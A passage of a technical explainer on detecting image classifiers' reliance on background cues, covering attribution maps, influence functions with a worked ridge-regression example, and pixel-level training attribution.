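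Ping-pong balls, hockey pucks and keyboard space bars were among the classes with the highest maximum ratios. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring pictures and found watermarks, but also badly drawn boxes and balls so small that they filled a single token. A model that uses the players to recognize a barely visible ball is using context as people do.

These ratios depend heavily on the attribution method. When Kang and colleagues computed them from Grad-CAM maps, the correlation with the token-removal ratios was between about 0 and 0.33. They also compared token removal on 4,375 pictures with a noise test like Singla and colleagues'. The two methods agreed on whether the ratio was above or below 1 for 60–80% of the pictures, depending on the model and the ratio. Some of this agreement would arise by chance if both methods put most pictures below 1. Kang and colleagues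 acknowledge that they didn't check their scores against known spurious cues.

### A test with a planted background cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran such a check in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, using a background cue they created. They pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. On pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals, the network gave the label that went with the background 97% of the time, which showed that it could do the task from the background alone.

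They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two masks that stood for the right answer. The first gives all the credit to the background and none to the animal. The second multiplies the first by the map that the same method produces for the background without the animal. The comparison used structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, which is 1 for identical images. These are some of the averages over 190 pictures:

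| Method | Similarity to the first mask | Similarity to the second mask |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

Kernel SHAP hides many combinations of regions and estimates each region's average effect. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the picture. Across all 15 methods, similarity to the second mask ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can reveal a spurious background.

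The second mask is a lenient standard, however, because it is made partly from the output of the method being scored. A high score shows mainly that the method's map of the background stays the same when an animal is added. VarGrad scores highest on this mask and nearly lowest on the first, perhaps because its maps are dark almost everywhere and therefore look alike.

In another experiment in the same paper, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the upper-layer parameters of an ImageNet-trained network with random numbers, which destroys much of what the network has learned. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. A method can therefore score 0.82 on the second mask even though its maps barely depend on a large part of what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues calibrated the similarity scores against random noise, which scored almost zero. A network trained on varied backgrounds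 would have been a more useful comparison, since its maps ought to score lower if the methods work.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use the maps. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of them had some experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs with the predicted breeds and the heat maps, and rated whether the classifier was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One version of the classifier had been trained on pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as canyons for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The test pictures paired breeds with the same backgrounds, so the predicted labels gave little sign that the classifier was relying on the background.

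With input-gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for the one trained on matched backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both, and the mean was slightly higher for the classifier trained on matched backgrounds (3.05 against 2.81). For each type of map, most participants said that this classifier's map had not highlighted the part they expected, yet some still recommended selling the classifier. Participants rejected other faulty classifiers, such as one trained on random labels, much more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They knew what the breeds looked like, so the study doesn't show how people would use the maps when they can't judge the labels themselves.

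### When attribution on the background is harmless

Even if a map correctly shows that a network uses background pixels, the network may not be relying on a spurious cue. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, tested whether background use implies such reliance, using computer-generated images of 82 German traffic signs. Three of their datasets had backgrounds that suited the sign, such as nature for a wildlife warning or a town for a warning about children, and the other three had random backgrounds. Within each set of three, the datasets differed in how much the camera angle varied. Sielemann and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset and measured what share of the positive attribution fell on the sign.

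For one network, a ConvNeXt-Small trained on signs seen from the front, Kernel SHAP put 65.9% of the attribution on the sign when the training backgrounds were random and 63.3% when they were matching. So about a third of the attribution fell outside the sign even when the background carried no information about it. Matching backgrounds lowered the sign's share in eight of nine comparisons, but by no more than 2.6 points. The choice of attribution method made a bigger difference. For a ResNet-50 trained with random backgrounds, the sign's share was 74% with Kernel SHAP and 92% with Grad-CAM.

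The classification task also affected the attribution more than the matching did. Kernel SHAP assigned 2.7 to 8.0 points more of its attribution to the sign for networks that had learned only round, only triangular or only rectangular signs than for networks that had learned all the shapes. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network uses a sign's outline to tell a triangle from a circle, and it can find the outline only by comparing the sign with what lies behind it. If so, the background can receive attribution even when the label has no link to the scenery. The single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to learn, which may account for part of the difference.

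Training on matching backgrounds raised accuracy by at most 0.04 points on matching test pictures and lowered it by at most 0.08 points on random ones. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background is not a fault in itself. The experiment supports this for clear pictures of signs, where every network was more than 99% accurate. It doesn't show how the maps behave when a network fails badly without its usual background. Better accuracy on matching pictures also doesn't prove that the reliance is harmless, because a network that relies on the sea to recognise dogs would also do better on pictures of dogs by the sea.

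A network may also use the background to correct its reading of the object. For example, the dogs in a collection might have paler fur than the cats, while the light varies between photographs. The animal's brightness then depends on both its fur and the light, while the brightness of the wall behind it depends only on the light. A good classifier subtracts the wall's brightness from the animal's, so the wall gets attribution even though it doesn't predict the label by itself. *Feature salience* (2026) calls such a feature a suppressor, and suggests that watermarks and sharp edges may also attract attribution just because they stand out.

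Some of the attribution on the background may be an artifact of the method. When Adhikari and Mopuri blacked out everything except the object, more than 30% of the attribution still fell on the black area, and replacing the black with random noise gave similar results. Blur in the maps from methods such as Grad-CAM probably explains some of this. So a background share of 30% may not show that the model relies on the background, and maps can highlight a cue that the model ignores.

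### When the map shows only the object

The opposite error is harder to notice, because a map that highlights only the dog looks reassuring. Adhikari and Mopuri show a photograph of a sofa outdoors. A ResNet-50's predictions for it included "lakeside", but the Grad-CAM map for the top prediction highlighted the sofa.

One possible explanation is that information about the background has already reached the object's position by the last layer, which Grad-CAM uses. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) found this kind of mixing in networks that outline objects. The researchers averaged a network's internal features over the object's pixels only and trained a simple classifier to predict the background's type from them. When object and background had matched in 95% of the training pictures, a few components of those features were enough to predict the background. If image classifiers mix information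 in the same way, Grad-CAM can highlight the dog when the features there also contain information about the sea.

Adhikari and Mopuri also compared the background's share of the attribution across the altered pictures of ImageNet-9. Changing the background lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 10 points on average, but among the pictures it still classified correctly, the background's share stayed about the same whether the background was original, similar or mismatched. They take this as a weakness of the attribution methods. The stable share may partly result from counting only correctly classified pictures, since in those the object outweighed the new background.

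The maps were better at comparing two networks. With ScoreCAM, a gradient-free relative of Grad-CAM, the background's share was below 40% for the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and above 60% for the one trained on the nine broad classes. The background gaps from the swapped pictures rank the two networks the same way. This agreement isn't guaranteed, since heat maps failed to distinguish the models in Moayeri and colleagues' noise experiments.

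### Cues that are missing from the picture

A better attribution method would not solve the problem of a cue that influences the label by its absence. Take the weaker network from the voting example. Its score can be written as

score = 2.2·dog + 5.8·sea − 2.9,

where "dog" is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and "sea" is 1 if the sea is present and 0 if it isn't, so the background adds either 2.9 or −2.9. A dog on a carpet scores −0.7 and gets the label "cat".

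Integrated gradients with an empty baseline, in which both inputs are 0 and the score is −2.9, gives the dog 2.2 and the sea 5.8 × (0 − 0) = 0. These attributions are complete, because they add up to the difference between −0.7 and −2.9. But the only evidence on the map favours "dog", so the map doesn't explain why the label is "cat". The missing sea had its effect through the −2.9, which is the baseline score and is not attributed to any part of the picture. Bacha and George's experiment with a red patch that appeared only in training images shows the same limit in a real network.

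Using a picture of an empty sea as the baseline would reveal the cause, because the sea's attribution would then be 5.8 × (0 − 1) = −5.8, a strong push towards "cat". But only someone who already suspected the sea would choose that baseline. The training images are a better place to look for an unsuspected cue, because the network learned it from them.

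## Finding which training images drove the label

Researchers can measure how much one training image contributed to a prediction by deleting the image, training the network again and seeing how the prediction changes. That change is called the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for every image in ImageNet would take more than a million training runs, so researchers usually estimate it from the network they already have. The best-known estimate is the influence function, which comes from 1970s statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to compute it for modern image classifiers.

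### Deriving the influence function

The derivation starts by changing an image's weight slightly instead of deleting the image. Let θ̂ be the trained parameters, which minimize the average loss over n training images,

R(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ),

where zᵢ is an image together with its label. If one image z gets a little extra weight ε, training minimizes R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ) instead, and the minimum moves by some small amount Δ. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

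∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε·∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

Close to θ̂, the gradient of R changes almost in a straight line: ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) ≈ ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R, which gives the rate at which each part of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because training had already reached the minimum. The small change in ∇L is multiplied by the small number ε, so it can be ignored. That leaves HΔ + ε·∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, or

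Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

This is a single Newton step, which treats the loss as a bowl of fixed curvature and jumps to its lowest point. By the chain rule, moving the parameters by Δ changes the loss on a test image by ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives the influence function:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Each image has weight 1/n in the average, so deleting one means setting ε to −1/n, and the estimated change in the test loss is −I/n. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that a negative I marks a helpful image, since giving it more weight would lower the test loss, and a positive I marks a harmful one. Some papers define I without the minus sign, which reverses the ranking. Replacing ∇L(z_test, θ̂) with the gradient of the "dog" score gives the effect on that score instead of the loss.

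The factor ∇L(z, θ̂) measures how strongly the training image still affects the parameters. For a linear classifier with the two-class loss given earlier, its magnitude is the magnitude of the image's features times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. If two images have features of equal magnitude, the gradient is 99 times as large for an image that the classifier gets wrong with 99% confidence as for one that it gets right with 99% confidence. Koh and Liang point out that outliers can dominate the parameters for this reason. The test gradient shows which parameters matter for this particular prediction.

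The inverse Hessian converts a training image's gradient into a change in the model's parameters. The same gradient moves the parameters further in directions where the training images vary little, because the loss curves less steeply there. The gradient for a cat by the sea points in such a direction, because few other images show the animal away from its usual background.

### A worked example with five images

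Suppose each picture has only two features, the object (+1 for a dog, −1 for a cat) and the background (+1 for sea, −1 for grass). The training set has two dogs by the sea, two cats on grass and one cat by the sea. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 finds the two weights that minimize the summed squared error plus the sum of the squared weights. The weights are 0.778 for the object and 0.111 for the background.

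An empty sea has no object, so its features are (0, 1) and its "dog" score is 0.111. Without the cat by the sea, the object and background features always match in training, and the regression gives each a weight of 0.444. Deleting this one counterexample raises the empty sea's score from 0.111 to 0.444.

The influence function uses the Hessian, which has 6 on its diagonal and 3 elsewhere after dropping a factor of 2 that cancels. The cat by the sea has features (−1, 1), a score of −0.667 and a label of −1, so its error is 0.333. Multiplying the features by the inverse Hessian gives (−0.333, 0.333), and multiplying that by the error gives (−0.111, 0.111). So the formula predicts that the background's weight will rise by only 0.111, and the score of an empty sea will rise by the same amount.

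The estimate has the right sign but is a third of the right size, because the formula holds the curvature fixed. In the direction that trades the object's weight against the background's, the curvature is 3. The penalty contributes 1 and the image of the cat by the sea contributes 2. The other four images contribute nothing, because their object and background always agree. Deleting the cat image lowers the curvature from 3 to 1, so the same gradient moves the weights three times as far.

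The cat's share of the curvature, 2/3, is its leverage h. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, recall a standard result for linear regression, that the real effect of deleting one example is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h. Here that is 0.111 divided by 1/3, or 0.333. The same calculation can be done for the other images and for groups of them:

| Deleted images | Predicted change in the score of an empty sea | Actual change |
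|---|---|---|
| The cat by the sea | +0.111 | +0.333 |
| One dog by the sea | −0.012 | −0.016 |
| One cat on grass | −0.012 | −0.016 |
| Both dogs by the sea | −0.025 | −0.044 |
| Both dogs by the sea and both cats on grass | −0.049 | −0.444 |

A common image has a leverage of only 2/9, so the formula gives it 7/9 of its real effect. The formula can therefore underrate the rare counterexamples that reduce the classifier's reliance on the background. In this example, the cat by the sea still ranks first, but its score is 9 times that of any other image, while its real effect is 21 times as large. Hu and colleagues construct regression data in which the ranking is also wrong, because the example with the highest leverage has the largest real effect but not the highest score.

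The last row of the table shows that adding up individual influences can underestimate the effect of a group. Each of the four common images seems unimportant because the network can learn the same pairing from the other three, but deleting all four changes the score nine times as much as the sum of their influences predicts. Hu and colleagues prove that removing c copies of an example has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one, which is always more than c. A network may therefore learn to rely on the sea from a thousand images of dogs by the sea, even though each image has an influence near zero.

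*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) examines removing a sizeable share of the training data. The estimated effects had large errors and were usually too small, but they still correlated with the real effects.

### Computing it for a large network

The standard ResNet-50 has 25.5 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 650 trillion entries and is far too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang compute only the product s = H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂), once per test image, without writing out the Hessian. Each training image then requires one gradient and one dot product with s.

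Their method relies on Hessian-vector products. For any vector v, the product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes when the parameters move along v, and software can compute it in about the time that a gradient takes. An algorithm called LiSSA starts from r = v and repeats the step

r ← v + (I − H)r,

where I is the identity matrix and a few random training images stand in for the full Hessian. If r stops changing, then Hr = v, so r is the H⁻¹v they wanted. The loss has to be scaled down first so that the steps converge. Koh and Liang got accurate estimates for a simple model without going through every training image. For deep networks LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, according to Zhu and Cangelosi, and a newer method called EK-FAC avoids them by approximating each layer's curvature with two small matrices that are easy to invert.

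The derivation also assumed that training had reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Training usually stops earlier, and a neural network's loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The Hessian H may then have no inverse, or its inverse may move some parameters the wrong way. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI and has the same effect as a penalty on large weights. Many researchers also replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no downward curvature.

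The choice of the damping term λ is somewhat arbitrary. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) found that small changes in λ changed the influence scores a lot in experiments with small networks.

### Dogs, fish and four children

Koh and Liang used influence functions to compare two classifiers trained on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet. One was Inception v3, a large convolutional network in which they trained only the last layer. The other was a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which compared pictures by their raw pixels. They chose a picture of a fish that both classified correctly and ranked the training images by their influence on each classifier's prediction.

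For the support vector machine, training images had less influence the further they were from the test image in pixel distance. Among the closest images, fish mostly helped the prediction and dogs mostly hurt it. Pixel distance mattered much less for Inception. The two training images that helped it most shared the distinctive features of clownfish, and the fifth most helpful was a dog.

In the five-image example, the cats on grass raise the "dog" score of an empty sea exactly as much as the dogs by the sea do, because the regression learns from them that a picture without sea is a cat. An image of a dog can help a network recognize a fish for the same reason. Anyone looking for a background cue should therefore look at the ranked images of both classes.

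Koh and Liang compared the classifiers on one test picture and did not sort the ranked images by background. Their comparison shows that two classifiers can reach the same answer from different training images, but it does not show whether Inception used the water.

Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of rare counterexamples, though it didn't use images. They trained a logistic regression to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital, after deleting 20 of the 24 children under ten. Three of the four remaining children had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list. Inspecting the model's weights would not have singled out these children, since 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than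 the one marking a child. A rare group can top the list even if the formula underestimates its effect, at least in a simple model with far more examples than features.

### What happened when the background was removed

If a network relies on the background, removing the background from a test image should change which training images influence its label. Aamir, Tamosiunaite and Wörgötter (2023), in *Interpreting the decisions of CNNs via influence functions*, tested this with VGG16, an older convolutional network. They used about 30,000 ImageNet training images and ten classes, including cats, buses and elephants. They replaced the background with white in five test images per class and computed a separate influence score for each of the network's 16 layers.

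The pattern of scores across the layers was much the same with and without the background. A clustering algorithm grouped these two versions together, while versions with an added texture or painting style formed their own groups. The network still recognized most of the images with a white background. Its average confidence fell only from 0.95 to 0.92 for birds, but from 0.50 to 0.34 for bicycles. Aamir and colleagues conclude that the network relied on the object rather than the background for its prediction.

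The influence scores are weak support for this. Their sizes varied widely. With the background removed, the average for goldfinches fell from about 473,000 to 38, while the average for elephants rose from 4.6 to 491. Aamir and colleagues didn't retrain the network to check any of the scores. They also call the image with the highest score the most influential, but with the sign in their formula, that image is the most harmful one. Because they changed only the test images, the experiment can't separate what the network learned from the objects in its training images from what it learned from their backgrounds.

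### How accurate the estimates are in deep networks

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the results of retraining. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86, even though training had not fully converged.

Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on a test image, deleted each in turn and briefly continued training from the existing parameters. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated and measured effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs. All these networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

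| Network | MNIST, test image with the highest loss | MNIST, test image with a median loss | CIFAR-10, test image with the highest loss | CIFAR-10, test image with a median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

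Each number comes from a single test image, so small differences mean little, but the decline with size is clear. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. The effect of weight decay was less consistent. Leaving it out lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51 in a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, but raised it from 0.42 to 0.69 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, for the test image with the highest loss.

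Some of the disagreement comes from the retraining rather than the formula. Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network for two more epochs without deleting anything, and the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. The effect of deleting one picture out of 1.2 million would be hard to detect against a change that large. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these checks in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and suspected that the validation procedure was at fault.

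K and Søgaard found the same problem with the leave-one-out effect in small networks. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and compared the influence scores of 1,000 training images:

| Method | Rank correlation between two training runs | Overlap between the top tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Actual leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% |
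| Influence functions | 0.01 | 26% |
| TracIn, using saved checkpoints | 0.83 | 56% |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.66 | 59% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.87 | 55% |

By chance, two top tenths would overlap by 10%. On such an easy task, deleting one digit probably changes almost nothing, so the leave-one-out scores may be mostly noise. A stable method can still be inaccurate, since the two gradient measures were among the most stable but also among the worst at finding training images that K and Søgaard had deliberately corrupted. Averaging the scores over several training runs made all the methods more stable.

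Training on the same data with different random choices produces a distribution of networks. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, defines an image's influence as the change in that distribution when the image is removed from the training data. The simplest version compares the averages of the distributions with and without the image. Predicted and actual leave-one-out effects were almost uncorrelated for single runs, but correlated well when averaged over many runs.

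Fixing the random choices doesn't solve the problem, because deleting one image can change which images appear together in every later batch. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, if training runs long enough and meets some technical conditions, influence functions approximate the effect on the distribution of trained networks even when the loss isn't bowl-shaped. This makes the poor correlations that Basu and colleagues found weaker evidence against influence functions, but it also means that a list of influential images from one trained network is unreliable.

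### Other estimators

The cheapest alternative drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. A large value means that a training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other. TracIn sums these products over checkpoints saved during training, each multiplied by the learning rate η at the time:

TracIn(z, z_test) = Σₜ ηₜ · ∇L(z, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(z_test, θₜ).

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, argue that the final network is enough, and that a badly approximated Hessian can be worse than using none. In a small non-linear test, gradient products separated mislabeled examples from correctly labeled ones, while ordinary influence scores did not.

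However, finding counterexamples is a different task from finding label errors. In the five-image example, the dot product of gradients gives the cat by the sea only 3 times the score of any other image, compared with 9 times for the influence function and 21 times in reality. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths of the gradients, which stops outliers from dominating the list. But it also gives all five images scores of the same size, so the counterexample no longer stands out.

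Unrolled differentiation traces the training run and calculates how a change in one image's weight would have altered every later step. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, it tends to outperform influence functions in experiments but needs more computing resources. SOURCE (2024) approximates it with fewer resources, and MAGIC (2025) is a more recent method of this kind.

The datamodels method trains many networks on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear model to predict a network's score on a test image based on which training images were in its subset. TRAK needs only a few trained networks because it treats each one as approximately linear in its parameters.

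The usual test for all these methods is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train networks on, say, 100 random halves of the data and record each network's score on a test image. They add up the attribution scores of the images in each half, then compute the rank correlation between those sums and the recorded scores. *FrED* (2026) still defines the measure this way. Zhu and Cangelosi used influence functions and got 0.50 for a small network on handwritten digits and 0.43 for a vision transformer on photographs of food. Both correlations are well above chance but much too low for a reliable ranking.

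The test also gives little information about counterexamples. A random half of the Waterbirds training set nearly always keeps between 20 and 36 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land, so the mix of groups hardly changes from one half to another. Hu and colleagues also object that the score assumes effects are additive, which they often aren't.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) divides each image's influence estimate by 1 − h, where h is a version of leverage that also works for classifiers. On the same kind of dog and fish data that Koh and Liang used, with 2,048 Inception features and 1,800 training images, the plain formula underestimated the effects of deleting groups of images unless the weight penalty was strong. The rescaled estimates were close to the true effects. On photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, the plain formula ranked the groups in the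 wrong order.

For a classifier in which only the last layer is trained, this correction takes almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to leave it out. Its accuracy for a whole deep network is unknown, because Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it only on logistic regression. It still adds up single-image effects, so for the four common images in the five-image example it would predict a change of 0.063, when the actual change is 0.444. Hu and colleagues recommend deleting the top image, recomputing the scores and repeating, which captures some of the interactions between images but takes more computation.

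*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a group of training images by how much more uncertain the prediction becomes without them. The method is meant to credit images that make the prediction more certain rather than mislabelled ones, and it favours varied groups over near-copies. Its reported results are competitive with those of other methods but not clearly better.

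### Reading a ranked list

An empty sea or a dog on grass is a better test image than a dog by the sea for finding out whether a classifier relies on the sea. In the five-image example, deleting the cat by the sea from the training set moves weight from the object to the background. A dog by the sea has both, so its score stays at 0.889, and a search for the training images that most influenced its label would miss the cat, which is the counterexample. The score of a dog on grass falls from 0.667 to zero.

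A list full of seascapes is not evidence by itself that the classifier relies on the background, because most of the training images of dogs show the sea. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images of waterbirds show water, so if 47 of the 50 most helpful waterbird images show water, that is about what a random choice would give. Each kind of object needs its own comparison. Only 5% of the landbird images show water, so a random choice of 50 would contain two or three. If 25 of the 50 most harmful landbird images show water, the background has clearly affected the ranking.

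The pattern should also hold across objects. For a picture of an empty sea, a training image of a dog on grass would count against the label "dog", just as a cat by the sea does, even though the dog image has that label. If images that break the usual pairing are mostly harmful for both animals, and images that follow it are mostly helpful, then background is a better explanation than any likeness between the animals. Repeating the count with other dog breeds and other empty seas guards against a coincidence in one picture.

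Some training images may rank high for every test image because they are mislabeled or otherwise odd. Ranking the training images for an unrelated picture, such as a cat on a sofa, will expose most of these. Averaging the influence scores over several training runs removes some of the noise. The list should also stay much the same when the test image changes slightly. This is worth checking because *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that small changes to the input can alter influence scores, especially when the input has many dimensions.

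Even a clear pattern doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on the background. The cat by the sea tops the list for an empty sea in a model whose background weight is only 0.111, because training on that image keeps the weight low. A high-ranking counterexample may mean only that the model would rely on the sea without it. The model's score for the empty sea, or a test with swapped backgrounds, is needed to tell whether it relies on the sea now.

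## Finding which part of a training image drove the label

Each influence score is a single number for a whole training image, so if the top-ranked images show dogs by the sea, we can't tell from the scores whether the dogs or the sea made those images influential. Training feature attribution gives each pixel of the training image its own score.

### Splitting one image's contribution

The five-image example shows the difficulty at its plainest once the cat by the sea is gone. Two dogs by the sea and two cats on grass remain, and an empty sea gets a "dog" score of 4/9. In ridge regression, Bacha and George point out, a score is exactly a sum of contributions from the training images:

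score(x\*) = Σᵢ yᵢ · x\*ᵀA xᵢ, with A = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹.

Here x\* are the features of the test image, xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and label of training image i, X is the table of all training features, and λ is the penalty on large weights. For the empty sea, each of the four images contributes 1/9, so ranking them by contribution is useless.

The vector x\*ᵀA has one number per feature, so each contribution splits further into a part from the object and a part from the background. The numbers for the empty sea are −4/9 for the object and +5/9 for the background. A dog by the sea has the value 1 for both features, so its sea adds 5/9 to the score and its dog subtracts 4/9. A cat on grass has −1 for both features and for its label, so the signs cancel and the split is the same.

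The dog's part is negative because the more of the label "dog" the regression attributes to the animal, the less weight it gives the sea. For a dog on a plain surface, with features (1, 0), the two values are swapped, so each dog in the training images adds 5/9 and the sea behind it subtracts 4/9. The sea in the training set therefore lowers the score of a dog photographed without any sea.

### Changing a training image instead of deleting it

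A deep network has no exact split like this one, but we can still ask how its prediction would change if the pixels of a training image were different. Koh and Liang derived this change in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, using the same argument they used for deleting a training image.

Let z be a training image with its label, and z′ the same image after adding a change δ to its pixels. Moving a little weight ε from z to z′ shifts the parameters by about

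−ε · H⁻¹(∇L(z′, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)).

A complete swap means ε = 1/n. The estimate applies to any δ, large or small. If δ is small, the difference between the two gradients is about ∇ₓ∇θL(z, θ̂)·δ, where ∇ₓ∇θL is the table of rates at which each parameter's gradient changes as each pixel changes. The chain rule then gives one number per training pixel:

I_pert(z, z_test) = −∇θL(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇θL(z, θ̂).

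A positive number means making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the loss on the test image. The most compute-intensive step, multiplying H⁻¹ by the test gradient, is the same as for ordinary influence scores, so the map adds little computation.

Koh and Liang used the formula mainly for training-set attacks, showing that changes to training images too slight for a person to notice can alter a network's predictions. They also remarked, in one sentence, that the formula could help identify which features of a training image are responsible for a prediction. Bacha and George therefore overstate slightly when they say the earlier work had not recognized this use.

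The formula and the split answer different questions. For one of the dogs by the sea, and the score of an empty sea, the calculations come out as follows:

| Calculation | Sea | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the image's contribution to the score | +0.556 | −0.444 |
| Change in the score per unit of a slight strengthening of the feature | +0.012 | −0.099 |
| Score lost if the feature is set to zero, influence estimate | +0.259 | −0.296 |
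| Score lost if the feature is set to zero, after refitting | +0.172 | −0.192 |

In all four rows, the sea in the training image raises the score and the dog lowers it, but the sizes of these effects differ widely between rows. I_pert, which calculates the effect of a slight change, gives the dog eight times as much influence as the sea, yet erasing either one has an effect of about the same size. The sea's I_pert value is tiny because two effects nearly cancel. Strengthening the sea increases the background's weight, but it also brings the image's own score closer to its label, and an image that fits better has less effect on the weights.

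The influence estimate for erasing a whole feature is about 50% larger than the real effect, but it preserves the relative sizes of the dog and sea effects. With a mask of the object, you can compute the estimate without pixel gradients by filling in the sea and taking the difference between two ordinary influence scores. *Pair the Dots* (2020) describes a similar calculation for text, which replaces one word of a training example with a placeholder and estimates how much that changes the importance of a word in a test sentence.

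In this example, erasing the sea from one image lowers the empty sea's score by 0.172, but deleting the whole image lowers it by only 0.016. Erasing the sea leaves a dog without a sea, which trains the regression to use the animal, whereas deleting the image leaves three others that reinforce the old pairing. So an image's background can have considerable influence even when the image as a whole has almost none. Anyone who draws maps only for the images ranked most influential may miss such an image.

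### Gradient cosine similarity and its pixel gradient

Bacha and George's recipe has two interchangeable parts, a score for the training image and a way of dividing that score among its pixels. For the first they chose gradient cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of the two images:

S(z, z_test) = ∇θL(z_test)ᵀ∇θL(z) / (‖∇θL(z_test)‖ · ‖∇θL(z)‖).

A negative score means a training step on one image would increase the loss on the other. For the second part, they took the gradient of S with respect to the pixels of the training image, ∇ₓS. They smoothed the map with SmoothGrad, adding the noise to the training image.

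They also tried influence functions, with less satisfactory results. For one test image, they show the ten training images that each method ranks as most influential. The ten chosen by the cosine look like the test image, while many of those chosen by the influence function look like outliers. Other researchers had reported the same problem. A known remedy, relative influence, divides each score by the size of the parameter change that the training image would cause. With very strong damping, the Hessian drops out of that formula, which then ranks the images in the same order as the cosine.

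This is a reasonable argument for the cosine if the aim is a list that people can make sense of, but in the five-image example the cosine also kept the cat by the sea from standing out. I also doubt that a list should be judged by whether it looks sensible, since a network that relies on the sea should sometimes produce a list that looks wrong.

In the four-image example, with "dog" as the label of the empty sea, the cosine's derivative is +0.354 for the sea and −0.354 for the dog. The two derivatives always cancel in a linear model with two equally strong features, because making the whole image stronger doesn't change the angle. The signs are right, but a heat map that displayed only the size of the gradient would colour the dog and the sea alike. The pixel scores also don't add up to the influence of the image.

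### Do the maps find the pixels that matter?

For most of their pictures, Bacha and George used Pascal VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object, and a ResNet-18 that they trained further on it for five epochs. The maps of the top-ranked training images mostly highlight the kind of object that the test image shows. A training image that contains both a person and a dog is more informative. Its map highlights the person when the test image shows a person, and the dog when the test image shows a dog. A map of what the network generally responds to in the training image would be the same for both test images. However, the two test images differ in label as well as in content, and the label enters the gradient directly, so the example doesn't show how much of the change comes from the test image itself.

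The maps can also help explain a misclassification. The network labelled one sheep "dog". The training images that most strongly influenced it against the correct label included a dalmatian, which looks rather like the sheep, and a picture of a dog and a sheep together. In the second image, the map highlighted the dog, a detail the ranking alone couldn't have shown.

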